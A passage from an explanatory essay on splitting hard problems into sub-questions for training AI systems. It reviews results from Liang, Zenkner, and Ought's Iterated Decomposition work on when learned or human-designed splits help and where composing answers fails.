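But X may still fail in the molecule case, even though it is free to find a shortcut. To learn a shortcut, X needs good labels for the molecule's property, and those labels depend on its answers to the simulation questions. If it can't learn to answer those questions, it never gets the data it needs to find the shortcut. The participant suggested that the decomposer could train a separate model on real measurements and consult it. That would probably work for molecules, but it relies on ground-truth labels, which the method is meant to do without.

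Liang and colleagues' results partly test both of the 2018 arguments. Before training, splitting did not help at all, and it reduced the weaker model's accuracy to almost zero. A learner trained on labels from such a system would get worse. Splitting helped after training, but that training used correct final answers.

There is more support for the idea that a learner can benefit from a split without following it. After longer training on the hardest problems, Liang and colleagues' model explicitly answered every sub-problem in only 42.6% of its responses. When they rewarded a response only if it did so, average accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%, though the strict format may have caused some of that loss. In another experiment, they used sub-problems only for the hardest training problems, and the model's direct solutions also improved by more than 10%.

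A problem can have good splits even when the learned ones fail. In Zenkner and colleagues' tests on longer programs, the reference splits had nearly twice the success rate of the best learned ones, so the decomposer had missed good splits. None of these experiments used a problem like the molecule, where the parts may be harder to learn than the whole, so they don't answer the objection for such problems.

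### Questions without exact rules

Exact rules exist for splitting problems about numbers and graphs into smaller ones, but not for splitting most questions in ordinary language. According to Evans and colleagues, OpenAI and Ought, a research organization that studied how to break down reasoning, had each run preliminary experiments by 2019 with people in place of the model.

Ought later worked with language models on questions about scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how a developer starts with a simple split, such as finding the relevant section and then answering from it. The developer compares the results with known answers, traces each mistake to the step that caused it, and then splits that step further or rewrites its instructions. The table shows accuracy on test questions that the developers had not used to design the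 splits:

| Task | Simpler method | Refined split |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess whether participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

People can therefore design useful splits for fairly messy questions. However, the developers always had correct answers to guide them, and most of the improvement came from helping the models use long texts, a particular weakness of models at the time. The models also did not train on the combined answers, so these results don't show whether errors would build up over repeated rounds.

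Combining the answers is also harder in ordinary language. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models gave the wrong final answer to about 40% of the questions for which they had answered every sub-question correctly. A valid composition rule, such as the one for permutation powering, always produces a correct final answer from correct sub-answers. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to judge how the parts of an answer fit together, and a model that imitates those judgments can get them wrong.

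Known answers to some questions might still help with questions whose answers nobody can check. The splits for scientific papers worked on papers that the developers had not used, and a decomposer that Zenkner and colleagues trained with solver feedback solved 42.3% of list problems from an outside source, compared with 33.0% for one that only copied. In both cases, the new problems closely resembled the old ones. A comparison of two transit systems may not closely resemble any question with a known answer.
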